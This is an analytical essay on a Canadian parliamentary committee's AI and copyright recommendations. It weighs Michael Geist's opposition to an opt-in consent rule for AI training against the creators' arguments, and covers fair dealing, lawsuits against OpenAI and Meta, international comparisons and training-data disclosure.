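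Recommendation 4 is less unusual. If it means that AI tools should put metadata or watermarks in the work people make with them, it roughly matches what the EU already requires of developers, but without the EU's exemption for standard editing. A compulsory visible label on all AI-assisted work would go well beyond the EU's rules.

The committee's broad wording has one advantage over Article 50, which is that it lists digital platforms among the sectors the rule would cover. China and India already make platforms check uploads, and California's platform duty begins in January. Under Article 50 alone, any duty to disclose that The Velvet Sundown was synthetic would have fallen on the person who invented the band, and Spotify would not have had to tell its listeners.

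## Why did Michael Geist oppose the lead recommendation?

Geist objected to one part of the lead recommendation, Recommendation 1(c), in which the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage asked the government to establish "a clear opt-in consent requirement" for training AI systems on copyrighted works. Developers would need the creator's prior authorization to use a work for text and data mining or to build a model. Geist predicted that many developers would leave out Canadian works instead of paying for permission, and that AI systems would then reflect less of Canada just as people were starting to rely on them for information and culture.

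Geist argued that extra costs and legal barriers would keep Canadian material out of AI models. He made this argument in his opening statement of 29 October 2025, which appears in *We Need More Canada in the Training Data* (2025), and applied it to the committee's finished report in *AI Without Canada*, a blog post from 24 April 2026. Geist holds a Canada Research Chair in internet and e-commerce law. He has testified before the heritage committee many times and criticized both the Online Streaming Act and the Online News Act.

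Geist objected to only part of the lead recommendation. At the hearing, he called transparency "basic table stakes" and said developers should have to disclose what their models contain, which is close to part (b). He also supported identifying AI-generated content.

### The creators' case for consent

Chip Sutherland, a Nova Scotia lawyer who manages the singers Feist and Mustafa Ahmed, argued that owners don't normally have to forbid each use of their property in advance. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage transcript, he imagined coming home to find a stranger watching baseball in his living room, who explains that he saw no opt-out sign on the door. Erin Finlay of Access Copyright, a collective that licenses published works, said an opt-out system "flips copyright on its head".

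The comparison to a stranger taking up the sofa is imperfect, because a singer still has her song after a developer copies it. Geist made a similar point when he told the committee that training isn't theft, since developers want the underlying data and don't republish the work. But Sutherland was talking about more than money. He said Mustafa is very particular about where he appears and whom he is associated with. Payment doesn't replace the right to refuse for an artist like that.

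Creators also complained that the existing tools for opting out don't work. The usual one is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website bots may copy. Arezki Raab of Copibec told the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage that bots regularly ignore the file or never read it. Music Canada pointed out that musicians' work is on many platforms they don't control, so they can't edit the files there. Cartt.ca reported another witness's claim that blocking a company's AI bots also removes a site from that company's search results. Opting out also doesn't affect copies that developers have already made.

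Geist accepts much of this. He told the committee that site owners should be able to allow search engines while refusing AI training, and that the opt-out model "hasn't been implemented very well", but he would fix that model rather than replace it.

Véronique Guèvremont said artists who opt out have almost no way to check whether developers have stopped using their work. The same problem exists under an opt-in system, since an author who has never consented can't check either unless developers disclose their sources. The main difference is what happens to creators who do nothing. The work of a poet who has never heard of robots.txt is included in the training data under an opt-out system but excluded under an opt-in system. Many creators will probably do nothing, so the default matters a lot, both to creators who feel exploited and to Geist, who wants their work included.

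The third argument is that a developer that can copy a work for free has little reason to buy a licence. Jennifer Brown, who heads SOCAN, the collective that licenses music to broadcasters and streaming services, said that keeping the Copyright Act intact would "bring people to the table". Patrick Rogers of Music Canada compared the present to the era of Napster, the file-sharing service that sharply reduced record sales around 2000. He said the industry recovered because his members insisted that music had value.

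Hugh Stephens, a former Canadian diplomat and retired Time Warner executive who writes about copyright, has become Geist's most persistent critic on this subject. His 2025 reply to Geist's testimony, *We need more Canada in the Training Data*, gives an example of a licensing market that shrank. After Parliament added an education exception to the Copyright Act in 2012, schools and universities outside Quebec began to drop their Access Copyright licences. Stephens blames the exception for the decline of educational publishing in Canada. The example makes the creators' fear understandable, though AI companies with billions to spend may not behave like schools on tight budgets.

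Consent would not guarantee a good income. Jonathan Roberge, a professor at a Quebec research chair on AI, told the committee that music streaming licences had not earned artists enough to live on.

### Would developers leave Canadian works out?

Geist's prediction has three steps:

1. A consent requirement makes it more expensive to train on Canadian works.
2. Developers can build good models without those works, so they leave them out.
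3. Future models contain less Canadian material, and their answers reflect Canada less.

The first step is partly right. A developer has to pay for the licence and also for finding the owner and agreeing on terms. If a company would pay $1 to train on a poem but would have to spend $50 on finding the poet and drawing up a contract, there will be no deal, even if the poet would have said yes. Stephens defends licensing in *Litigation vs. Licensing for AI Training* and an earlier post, but acknowledges this problem. Stephens says somebody has to identify millions of individual creators, put a value on each use and keep administrative costs from using up small royalties. The Copyright Board of Canada lists 36 collectives, and a developer that wants every kind of work would have to deal with many of them.

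Collectives could reduce these costs with an "extended" licence, which covers both members and non-members. Spain proposed one for AI but withdrew the proposal after rights holders objected. Such a licence would probably not satisfy Recommendation 1(c), because the non-members would not have given prior authorization.

Geist describes the requirement as a rule about Canadian works, but Recommendation 1(c) covers "copyrighted works" without mentioning nationality. A developer in Toronto would presumably need consent to train on American novels as well as Canadian ones. A developer in Texas might not need it for either, since a country's copyright law generally governs copying within its borders. The rule would then make it more expensive to train models in Canada, without making Canadian works more expensive than foreign ones.

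This supports another of Geist's warnings, that AI development will move abroad if Canada makes it harder or more expensive. But it weakens the prediction that companies will exclude Canadian works, because a company that left Canada to avoid the rule could keep copying those works elsewhere. Companies are more likely to exclude them if they fear that Canadian owners will sue in Canada over models trained abroad. Parliament could also apply the rule to every model offered in Canada. A company would then need consent for foreign works too, and might prefer to leave the market. The committee didn't say how far the rule should reach.

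On the second step, Geist told the committee that The New York Times is worth more to a model than a local paper, and that creators of small works may find the payments disappointing. Sutherland agreed that one artist is "a tiny drop in the bucket" but argued that if a model can be built without Feist's work, letting her refuse doesn't harm the technology. He is right about any single singer, but if most Canadian singers were left out, mostly because nobody asked them for permission, the result would be the one Geist fears.

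News is harder to replace, at least for questions about Canada. Researchers at McGill University tested four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, on 2,267 Canadian news stories. They reported that AI systems depend on Canadian journalism for information without offering payment or proper attribution, according to CFJC Today. A developer might therefore be reluctant to do without Canadian newspapers.

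Yet Nikita Roy of Newsroom Robots Lab, which helps news organizations use AI, described something close to exclusion already happening. She told the committee that ChatGPT does not show news from the Canadian publishers suing its maker, OpenAI, and answers questions about Canada from other sources, including foreign ones. Roy still called it "a really great product" for users. Her example concerns the sources ChatGPT displays rather than its training data, and she linked it to a lawsuit rather than a consent rule. But it suggests that users will accept substitutes, as Geist's second step requires.

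Developers may also need less human-made work, whether Canadian or foreign. Wyatt Tessari-L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada told the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage that models that have to scrape creative works are probably "a passing phase". If he is right, developers will find it easier to refuse to pay for licences, and creators may have only a few years to sell them.

The third step assumes that more Canadian works in the training data will lead to better representation of Canada. That is plausible, but years of copying without permission have not represented everyone well. Marc-Olivier Ducharme of ArtIA, a Quebec arts and technology project, said current models can imitate his French without understanding Quebec's culture. He thought Acadians were worse off because developers had collected less data about them. Free access to works is evidently not enough for small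 cultures, but a rule that left less Acadian material in the training data would be unlikely to help.

Archita Ghosh's company, Rezolution Pictures, needed respectful images of Indigenous people for its documentary *Red Fever* but could not find them in stock libraries or get them from existing AI platforms. It made its own small dataset, with the consent of the artists whose images and research it used. This shows that consent and better representation can go together, at least for one film. A general-purpose model needs far more material, and few developers would take that much care with each community.

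Works that need no negotiation could fill some of the gap. Foreign authors write about Canada, and some Canadian owners would let developers use their work for free. Public documents are only a partial solution. The general permission to reproduce the committee's own report, for example, excludes copying "for commercial purpose of financial gain".

Geist's prediction is most convincing for small works whose owners are hard to find, provided the rule affects the companies building the main models. It is less convincing for newspapers and large music catalogues, because developers have more reason to want them.

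### Is the Online News Act a good precedent?

Geist wrote that the consequences of a consent requirement are easy to predict "because we have seen it before". He meant the Online News Act, which requires Meta and Google to compensate news outlets for displaying their content. Meta responded by blocking news on its platforms in Canada, and Google set up a $100 million fund for publishers in exchange for an exemption from the Act.

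Geist told the committee that Meta's news block had removed much of the quality news from its platforms and that poorer substitutes had replaced it. Outlets lost the readers who used to arrive through links on those platforms. Some publishers that had opposed taking Google's money now felt they had to accept it because their competitors did. He also thought it was unclear whether Google's payments exceeded what publishers had been getting from Google and Facebook under earlier deals.

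These are reasonable criticisms of the Act, but Geist did not quantify the losses in his testimony. Separating the effect of Meta's block from other causes would take some care. Rudyard Griffiths of The Hub told the committee that news organizations had also reported significant drops in search engine traffic in 2025, as more people got their answers without clicking on a link.

The comparison between the news block and exclusion from training data is sound in one important way. In both cases, a large company can drop Canadian material if it costs more than it is worth. The company doesn't lose much, because Canada is a small market and most users will keep using the product.

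Recommendation 1(c) differs considerably from the Online News Act, however. The Act made platforms pay for news even when the publisher was glad to have the link, whereas the recommendation would let an owner consent without charging. A novelist who mainly wants AI systems to have information about her books could agree to their use, and a publisher could post a general permission on its website. The danger is greater for creators who never get round to giving permission.

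Blocking news links is also much easier than removing Canadian works from training data. Meta needed a list of news outlets and their web addresses. A developer would have to work out which of billions of pages, songs and pictures belong to Canadians, many of whom publish on foreign platforms. It might use a rough filter, such as leaving out sites with Canadian addresses, and so exclude people who would have agreed to the use of their work. Models already trained on Canadian works would keep what they learned unless the developer retrained them.

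The losses would also fall on different people. When Meta removes a link, the publisher loses visitors and may lose advertising income. A songwriter whose work is missing from a model doesn't directly lose listeners, and may even be relieved. Any loss falls on people who later ask the model about Canadian music. A creator's sensible decision to refuse may therefore leave the public with a worse model. Geist's argument is strongest here because it identifies a public interest that neither the creator nor the developer has much reason to consider.

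Geist also wrote that Griffiths had made "the same point more bluntly", but Griffiths's main complaint, which the Conservative members noted, was about Google's access to subscriber-only articles. He said this access "removes any bargaining power" over what that content is worth. A consent requirement would give owners that power. Griffiths wanted as little government intervention as possible, so he may not have supported Recommendation 1(c), but his experience with Google is a better argument for consent than against it.

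### Can licensing put Canada into the models?

In *Like Wasps at a Picnic*, his May 2026 reply, Stephens called Geist's warning a standard threat that the AI industry uses to play countries off against one another. He had answered the claim about exclusion the year before. He argued that developers want reliable, well-organized material and that the record shows they will pay for it as long as the law does not let them take it for free, so Canadian works would enter the models through licences.

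The University of Glasgow's CREATe Centre has documented 274 licensing deals, Stephens reported in July 2026. In music, Universal, Sony and Warner licensed their catalogues to the AI start-up Klay in November 2025, and Warner also reached agreements with Udio, Suno and Stability AI. The committee cited these deals as evidence that its principles can work in practice. In news, OpenAI has signed with The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times, Le Monde and others. In 2025, the Writers' Union of Canada was studying a proposed agreement for HarperCollins to license some non-fiction authors' works to Microsoft.

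These deals show that developers sometimes pay. Geist told the committee that "where there is real value, there will be payment", and wrote in April that there was plenty of room for deals without a new rule. The deals support him on that point, since companies made them while courts were still deciding whether training needs permission. Stephens gives a good reason why they did: the threat of a lawsuit makes a licence look cheap. More than 100 copyright cases against AI companies are under way in the United States alone.

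So the deals are evidence against a law that would let developers train freely, because it would remove the threat. They are weaker evidence for Recommendation 1(c), which would replace an uncertain threat with a firm obligation. Owners would have more bargaining power, but developers would also have more reason to avoid anyone whose work they did not particularly need.

The deals also provide little evidence about small markets. Stephens does not break down the 274 by country or language, and the companies he names are mostly large. Le Monde publishes in French, but for readers in France, so a model trained on it will not learn much about New Brunswick. Klay's licences may cover Canadian artists signed to one of the three big record companies. Sutherland expected independent musicians to follow the big rights holders, as they did with streaming.

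Smaller creators could take longer to benefit. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* explains that a voluntary collective licence covers only those who know about it and choose to join. Independent creators often lack the time or knowledge to do so, so the catalogue stays incomplete and developers don't get the legal certainty they want. *Licensing of Text for Generative AI* (2025) describes a rapidly emerging market that has no standard form of licence yet.

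In 2025, Canadian collectives were still preparing to offer AI licences. In its strategic plan for 2025 to 2028, Access Copyright promised only to explore adding AI uses to its business licences. Similar collectives in the United States, Britain and Australia had begun to offer AI licences by then, but these let companies use protected works with AI tools internally and did not cover training a generative model.

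Stephens's answer therefore works best for owners who already have something a developer wants and someone to negotiate for them. Licensing could also work for French-language writers and small publishers if collectives signed up most of them and offered developers one simple licence. The government could help pay for this. Until such a licence exists, a consent requirement would probably leave many of these creators unpaid and their work unused in training models.

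### Was the witness list one-sided?

Geist also complained about the hearings, writing that the "overwhelming majority" of the 43 witnesses represented rights organizations, cultural industry associations and cultural-policy advocates. Readers can check his claim against the witness list in Appendix A of the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's report, although it contains only 41 names. The list omits Jonathan Roberge and his colleague Étienne Grenier, both of whom the committee quotes, and adding them brings the total to 43.

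| Whom the witness represented | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Copyright collectives (Access Copyright, Copibec, SOCAN) | 4 |
| Unions, guilds and authors' associations | 8 |
| Music, book and film industry associations | 6 |
| Cultural coalitions, federations and policy bodies | 5 |
| **Subtotal: the groups Geist described** | **23** |
| Technology companies, AI organizations and the video game industry | 8 |
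| Other academics and researchers | 5 |
| Individual artists, an artists' manager, a producer and an arts project | 4 |
| News organizations and news technology | 3 |
| **Total** | **43** |

The groups Geist described supplied 23 of the 43 witnesses (53%), a majority but not an overwhelming one. Several of them sent two people. If each organization or independent witness counts once, they make up 16 of 34, slightly less than half. Some classifications are debatable. For example, the video game association represents a cultural industry, but its members make software and its witness spoke mostly about the benefits of AI.

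The hearings were more lopsided on consent than the table suggests, because affiliation is only a rough guide to what people said. At least five witnesses from outside the 23 also complained about AI companies using work without permission or payment: Sutherland, Guèvremont, Roy, Ghosh and Vicky Mochama of PressForward. In its discussion of training and copyright, the committee names only four people who defended training without permission: Geist, the artist Eric Chan and the two representatives of Meta. Geist therefore exaggerated about the list as a whole, but he described the copyright debate fairly.

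Geist was more positive about the hearings at the time. The day after he testified, he wrote that the committee's study had "featured a broader range of perspectives" than the government's own short consultation on AI. The last two meetings, held after he wrote that, did not noticeably narrow the range of witnesses. Of the ten people they added, half came from unions and guilds, and the rest included representatives of the video game association and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute.

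Stephens replied that this was, after all, the heritage committee. He pointed to a similar case in 2019, when the heritage committee and the House's industry committee published conflicting reports on copyright. Geist attacked the heritage committee's report as one-sided then too, although he had also testified for that study. Stephens thought members had heard both arguments, found one more persuasive and were entitled to say so. He thought Geist's main complaint was that they hadn't taken his advice.

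Stephens has his own point of view, having spent part of his career at a large media company. In *My Appointment to the Copyright Board of Canada*, he announced that he would join the board part-time in November 2026. The board approves royalty rates but does not make copyright policy.

His answer explains why cultural groups dominated the hearings, and it was proper for a heritage committee to listen to them. But Recommendation 1(c) would affect every company that trains AI models in Canada, including those with no interest in culture. The committee heard from only one large developer of such models, so it was not well placed to judge the cost. The witness list does not show who else the committee invited, so it is unclear whether other developers declined or never had the chance to appear.

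### Did the recommendation follow from the testimony?

Geist accused the committee of presenting its conclusions as a consensus. He quoted its own statement that the testimony "did not yield a consensus" on how to balance innovation with the protection of creators. He had made a similar complaint to another committee, according to a House of Commons transcript, saying that the published summaries of the government's 30-day AI consultation did not fully reflect the responses.

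The committee handled disagreement more carefully in the body of its report than in the conclusion. The body explains Geist's argument for an opt-out system before noting that "most witnesses" opposed one, though the passage cites only five people and a brief from Music Canada. In the conclusion, immediately after admitting the lack of consensus, the committee wrote that "witnesses" wanted authorization, remuneration and transparency and rejected exceptions for text and data mining. It did not mention there that Geist and Meta disagreed with those witnesses.

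Stephens is right that weighing conflicting evidence is the committee's job, and it can make a recommendation without a consensus among witnesses, but its members never explained how they weighed the evidence. They reported Geist's warning that developers might exclude Canadian content, then recommended the consent requirement without saying why they thought he was wrong or how they would limit the damage if developers did exclude it.

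The recommendation also differs from what many creators' groups requested. The Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions, for instance, asked for "no exception for text and data mining", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. That would leave the Copyright Act as it is, whereas the committee wanted the government to "establish" a requirement. Even Stephens, who supports opt-in if it simply means that developers need a licence, sees no need for an additional step.

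Geist overstates his case when he writes that the recommendations resolve every tension in a single direction. Recommendation 8, on regulating harmful outcomes rather than the technology, came from witnesses worried about overregulation. Recommendation 7 would help creators experiment with AI. In Recommendation 2, the committee asked the government to invest in AI tools trained on content that represents Canada, which is close to the public AI systems Geist had proposed. The developers of those tools would need creators' consent as well.

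## Would a consent requirement change Canadian copyright law?

Geist and the creators' groups disagree about what Canadian law already requires. Geist thinks most copying for AI training "would likely qualify as fair dealing", which needs no permission. If he is right, Recommendation 1(c), the consent requirement, would take away a right that developers already have. The creators' groups believe that training without a licence already infringes copyright, so the committee would only be asking the government to state existing law more clearly.

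Stephens agrees with the creators that the Copyright Act, properly interpreted, already prevents this kind of copying. No Canadian court has decided who is right.

### Is AI training a permitted purpose?

Judges apply fair dealing in two steps. They first check whether the copying served a purpose listed in the Act: research, private study, education, parody, satire, criticism, review or news reporting. If it did, they consider whether the copying was fair. The American equivalent, fair use, has no closed list of purposes, which is one reason why US rulings in favour of AI companies may not carry over to Canada. The law firm Smart & Biggar discusses this problem in *AI training copies blessed as fair use by U.S. court*.

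The leading Canadian case is *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2004. Legal publishers had sued because a Toronto library photocopied court decisions and other legal material for lawyers. The Court ruled for the library and described fair dealing as a users' right. It also interpreted "research" broadly to include work lawyers do for paying clients.

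Suppose a company in Toronto buys one paper copy each of 10,000 Canadian novels. It scans them without asking anyone, trains a model on the scans, and sells subscriptions to a chatbot that can write fiction. All the copying takes place in Canada, so the Copyright Act clearly applies.

The company would argue that analysing the novels to find patterns in how people write was research, and that research can be commercial under *CCH*. The novelists would reply that the lawyers in *CCH* wanted to learn something from the documents, while this company wanted raw material for a product. John Illingworth of the Association of Canadian Publishers made a similar argument to the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage. He said fair dealing was meant for individual researchers, scholars, parodists and satirists, and had become a "mechanism for industrial-scale copying".

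Stephens finds it hard to imagine which purpose would apply. Smart & Biggar is more cautious, and its Mondaq article calls it unclear whether the existing purposes cover training a general-purpose language model. The firm notes that even a generous interpretation has limits, since courts refused to consider parody and satire as fair dealing until Parliament added them to the list of purposes in 2012. If a judge treated AI training the same way, the company would lose at the first step, however little harm it had done.

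### Would copying 10,000 novels be fair?

If the company got past the first step, a judge would consider the six factors in *CCH*: the purpose, character, and amount of the copying, the alternatives to it, the nature of the work, and the effect of the copying on the work. No single factor is decisive, and the company would have to prove that its copying was fair.

The company's commercial purpose counts somewhat against it. The Supreme Court wrote in *CCH* that commercial research may be less fair than charitable research, but it ruled for a library that served law firms.

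"Character" refers to what the company did with the copies. It made one scan of each book, nobody read the scans, and it could delete them after training. The Court treated wide distribution as a sign of unfairness, but the company distributes nothing unless its chatbot reproduces long passages. The authors would stress that the copying was systematic and that the company could reuse the scans for every later model.

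The amount copied seems to weigh against the company because it copied every novel in full, and Stephens stresses that fair dealing limits how much of a work people can use. But the Supreme Court accepted in *CCH* that a researcher sometimes needs a whole article or judgment, and a model can't learn how a plot develops from two pages. In *SOCAN v. Bell Canada*, a 2012 case about song previews, the Court assessed the amount for each work separately, so the total of 10,000 books would matter under "character" instead. The comparison with *SOCAN* is limited, though, because the previews were short extracts and the company copied whole books.

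The company has a surprisingly good argument on alternatives, even though it could have bought licences. The Court held in *CCH* that the availability of a licence is not relevant to fairness, because otherwise owners could narrow users' rights by offering to sell permission. The authors could answer that the company should have used novels whose copyright has expired. Those are free, but a model trained on novels from the 1920s would poorly reflect how Canadians write now.

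The nature of the work probably matters least. The novels were already published, so the company revealed nothing confidential. The novelists could argue that the public's interest in reading court decisions, which helped the library in *CCH*, doesn't apply to thrillers.

The effect on the work is the most contested factor. The company would argue that nobody subscribes to a chatbot in order to read a particular novel, so the scans don't replace sales of any of the 10,000 books. The authors would point to two other kinds of harm:

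- The chatbot helps people produce a large number of new novels that compete with human ones. In the US, lawyers call this "market dilution", and several outside briefs in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI attack the idea, as Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports.
- The authors lose the fees that the company would have paid for a licence. J.B. MacKinnon, who is suing Meta over three of his books, seeks damages for lost licensing revenue, among other things, according to Singh (2025), in *Canadian author files class action against Meta for allegedly training AI*.

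The claim about lost fees is partly circular, because the company owes a fee only if it needed permission. The claim about competing novels avoids that problem, but the court in *CCH* referred to copies that compete with the original work, and a new novel in the same genre isn't a copy. The authors would also need evidence, and the publishers in *CCH* had little to show that photocopying hurt their sales. A US judge who ruled for Meta in June 2025 wrote that the authors in that case had "made the wrong arguments" and had failed to build a record to support the right one, according to an AFP story on SpaceDaily.

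On these facts, the authors have the stronger case on purpose and amount, while the company has the stronger case on character and probably on alternatives. A judge could reasonably decide either way, though good evidence about the market for novels might settle the question. Geist's "likely" and Stephens's view that fair dealing is "doubtful to say the least" are therefore both too confident.

The company's position would be worse if it had downloaded the novels from a pirate site. Smart & Biggar note that at least one US court has tied the fair use defence to whether a company obtained its copies lawfully. There is also now less Canadian guidance on fair dealing in digital works. The Federal Court had declared that Parks Canada's use of articles from the news site Blacklock's Reporter was fair dealing. In 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal set aside the declarations because Blacklock's had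 already dropped its infringement claim, so the declarations had no practical use in the dispute.

Recommendation 1(c) would probably change the law even if the authors won in court. Suppose a graduate student copies the same 10,000 novels to study how Canadian writers describe winter. She has a much better claim to be doing research, earns nothing from it and produces no competing fiction. But the recommendation covers all text and data mining (TDM) of copyrighted works, with no exception for universities, so she would need permission from every author. If a court agrees with the creators' groups, they can fairly say that a consent requirement restates the law on commercial training, but that argument doesn't apply to the student's research.

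### What have Canadian courts decided?

In June 2025, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the courts would determine where to draw the line, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Two US decisions find that reproducing works to train large*. So far, Canadian courts have ruled on where authors and publishers can sue and on which copying Canadian law covers, but not on whether AI training is fair dealing.

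The best-known case is the news publishers' lawsuit against OpenAI, which began in late 2024 (CFJC Today, *Culture minister says 'serious conversation' needed about AI systems and news media*, 2026). The plaintiffs, who include Torstar, The Globe and Mail, Postmedia, CBC/Radio-Canada and The Canadian Press, argue that OpenAI copied their articles to train ChatGPT without permission or payment. They also accuse the company of bypassing technical protections, breaking contracts and enriching itself unjustly (Smart & Biggar, *Top five 2025 trends in Canadian copyright law*). Some of these other claims could succeed even if the copying was fair dealing.

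OpenAI responded that the case belonged in a US court. In 2025, Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court allowed it to continue against six of the ten OpenAI companies the publishers had sued (Carters, *Jurisdictional Ruling Opens Door for Canadian Copyright Claims Against AI Companies*). According to the law firm Cassels, the judge found a sufficient connection to Ontario, partly because the publishers alleged that OpenAI had taken material from Canada or sent copyrighted material back into the country. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026 (The Canadian Press, *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead*, 2026).

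This was a limited victory for the publishers, because Justice Kimmel left for later in the case whether the Copyright Act applies to copying outside Canada. The Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) explains that this question is separate from whether the court has authority over the company. An Ontario judge may have authority over a company because it does business in the province and still conclude that Canadian copyright law does not cover what it did on a server in Texas.

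A different court reached that conclusion 11 days after the Ontario appeal ruling. In *Clare v. Meta*, four authors had sued in the Federal Court over the training of Meta's Llama models. Justice Gagné struck out their statement of claim on 24 November 2026 (Sookman, 2026). The claim failed because Meta had done the copying and training in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026), published by a company that sells AI writing software. The judge didn't have to decide whether training in Canada would infringe copyright.

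The Federal Court's ruling does not bind the Ontario courts, and the publishers may have a stronger connection to Canada if they can prove that OpenAI copied articles from servers there. But they face a similar problem. In *No Surprise*, Stephens reports Sookman's point that Justice Kimmel relied heavily on a Supreme Court decision about transmitting works to the public. AI training, however, involves reproducing works, and a court might find that a reproduction occurs only where someone makes the copy.

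*Clare* is also a problem for the committee. If the Copyright Act does not apply outside Canada, a consent requirement in it probably would not either, and Meta could keep training in the United States without asking Canadian authors. The government could avoid this by applying the requirement to the sale or use of a model in Canada. But that would be a considerable change to copyright law, and the creators' groups could no longer describe the requirement as a restatement of existing law.

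More rulings may come from other lawsuits:

- In British Columbia, MacKinnon has proposed class actions against Meta and several other AI companies. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *WORLD Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026) lists Anthropic, Databricks and Nvidia among the defendants.
- In Quebec, the same list includes two plaintiffs, Robillard and Sabourin, who are each suing both Meta and OpenAI. Meta has raised its territorial argument in British Columbia and Quebec too, at a hearing in October.
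- VerticalScope, which runs online forums, sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to Mach (2026), in *VerticalScope sues OpenAI, claims AI giant infringed copyright by scraping content*, this was only the second known Canadian copyright claim against the company that was not a class action.
- A coalition of news publishers sued Anthropic in Ontario in October 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026).

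A judge could reject any of these on territorial grounds without ruling on fair dealing, as happened in *Clare*. The AI companies could also win before fair dealing comes up if a court accepts Meta's argument that training doesn't use anything copyright protects. It may therefore be years before a Canadian court rules on a case like the 10,000 novels.

### Would Canada be an outlier?

Geist wrote that mandatory consent would leave Canada "an outlier compared to peer jurisdictions", citing the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Israel and the United States. Stephens replied that Geist had left out the United Kingdom and Australia because they didn't suit his argument.

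The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organizations copy works for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access, for any purpose including commercial training, unless the owner has opted out. Owners of online works opt out in a form that software can read, such as a robots.txt file. Once an owner has opted out, a developer needs permission. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs.

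Article 4 and Recommendation 1(c) therefore lead to the same result in theory for a publisher that reliably opts out. The two rules differ for copyright owners who do nothing and for the graduate student. Article 3 would allow her to copy the novels if she worked at a European university, so Canada would be stricter than the EU on research.

Japan permits copying for data analysis, including AI training, and copyright owners cannot opt out. The exception does not apply if the copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Geist presents Japan's law as more permissive than the EU's, while Stephens says Japan defined the exception narrowly to protect its own cultural industries. Both could be right, because the exception's scope depends on what counts as unreasonable harm.

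Singapore's exception for computational data analysis covers commercial use, so it supports Geist fairly well. Israel is a weaker example because its government's opinion that fair use generally permits AI training doesn't have the force of a court ruling.

American law is less settled than Geist's reference to "the views of many in the United States" might suggest. In June 2025, one federal judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books for training was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair. The judge in the Meta case also ruled for the company but warned that the decision didn't make its training lawful in general. In September 2026, an appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' win against a former rival of Westlaw, its legal database, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The rival had built a competing search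 tool, so the case is a poor guide to how courts will treat general-purpose chatbots.

The US government has sided with OpenAI in the New York Times copyright lawsuit, according to AFP's *U.S. government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026). In early November, the two sides were still waiting for a ruling in the case, which involves 10.8 million works.

The United Kingdom and Australia have moved in the other direction. In March 2026 the British government stepped back from its plan for an opt-out exception like the EU's. Stephens reports that 97% of respondents to its consultation, from both the technology and creative sectors, had rejected the plan. This shows that an opt-out can displease both sides, though it doesn't measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part. British law already allows TDM for non-commercial research, which would cover the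 graduate student. Australia has said it will not create a TDM exception, according to Stephens.

| | Is commercial training allowed without permission? | What can an owner do? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, with lawful access | Opt out |
| Japan | Yes, unless it unreasonably harms owners | Show unreasonable harm |
| Singapore | Yes, for computational data analysis | Little, if the exception applies |
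| Israel | Generally yes, in the government's opinion | Dispute fair use in court |
| United States | Depends on the case | Dispute fair use in court |
| United Kingdom | No specific exception; government paused its plan for one | License the work or sue |
| Australia | No specific exception; government has ruled one out | License the work or sue |
| Canada today | Undecided | License the work or sue |
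| Canada under Recommendation 1(c) | No | Refuse by doing nothing |

Britain and Australia have declined to add an exception to their existing copyright laws, but neither has adopted an explicit consent requirement like the committee's. Geist is therefore right that Recommendation 1(c) would be unusual among these countries as a written rule. The practical result for commercial developers could still be much the same as in Britain or Australia, where a company without a licence takes a legal risk.

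Canada would also not be an outlier if it left the Copyright Act alone, as many creators' groups asked. Like Australia, it has no TDM exception. The government could wait for the courts to rule, or combine a consent rule for commercial training with an exception for research. The second option would answer part of Geist's objection, although he would presumably still prefer an opt-out.

### What would developers have to disclose?

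In Recommendation 1(b), the committee asked the government to require more transparency about the copyrighted works used in training, "including disclosure of training data sources". The stated purpose is to make licensing possible. Erin Finlay of Access Copyright told the committee that artists need to know which works developers are using before they can license them. Another witness, Lisa Broadfoot, said disclosure also helps producers identify infringement.

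Disclosure would be useful however the courts rule on fair dealing. If training requires permission, authors need to know whether a developer used their books without it. If fair dealing covers some training, a judge still has to know what the developer copied and how it got the copies. Finlay said the secrecy around models places "impossible evidentiary burdens" on creators who try to enforce their rights.

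The committee didn't specify how detailed the disclosure should be. The company in Toronto could easily list its 10,000 novels by title and author. A developer that copied billions of web pages could list the websites, but could hardly list every work on them. One page may contain an article, four photographs and 200 readers' comments, all with different owners. Because copyright exists without registration, nobody has a complete list of those owners. The EU asks for a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, which is more realistic, but a summary that names only the largest websites wouldn't help a poet find out whether a developer had copied her work.

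Developers may object that their training data is a trade secret. Patrick Rogers of Music Canada expected them to complain about giving away the "secret sauce", and replied that the ingredients of a Pepsi don't explain how to make one. A company that publishes its list of sources can still keep secret how it filters and combines the data. However, a model's quality depends partly on the choice of sources, so a detailed list would probably give competitors some help.

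Some developers may say they don't know what is in their data. Margaret McGuffin of Music Publishers Canada was sceptical, and told the committee about leaked datasets that contained specific YouTube links, sorted by category, genre and artist. For developers with such datasets, disclosure would mostly mean publishing lists they already had. Disclosure would be harder for a small Canadian company that adapts another developer's model, because it can't disclose sources that the original developer has kept secret.

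Alexandra Kearney of Artificial Agency objected on more technical grounds. She doubted that developers could make models transparent without affecting their performance, because a model doesn't copy directly from training data to output. She compared this to her own photography, where she couldn't say which artists had influenced a particular edit. This is a good argument against requiring developers to trace a song back to the recordings that shaped it. It is less convincing against Recommendation 1(b), because a developer can keep a list of the files it used without being able to explain what the model learned from each.

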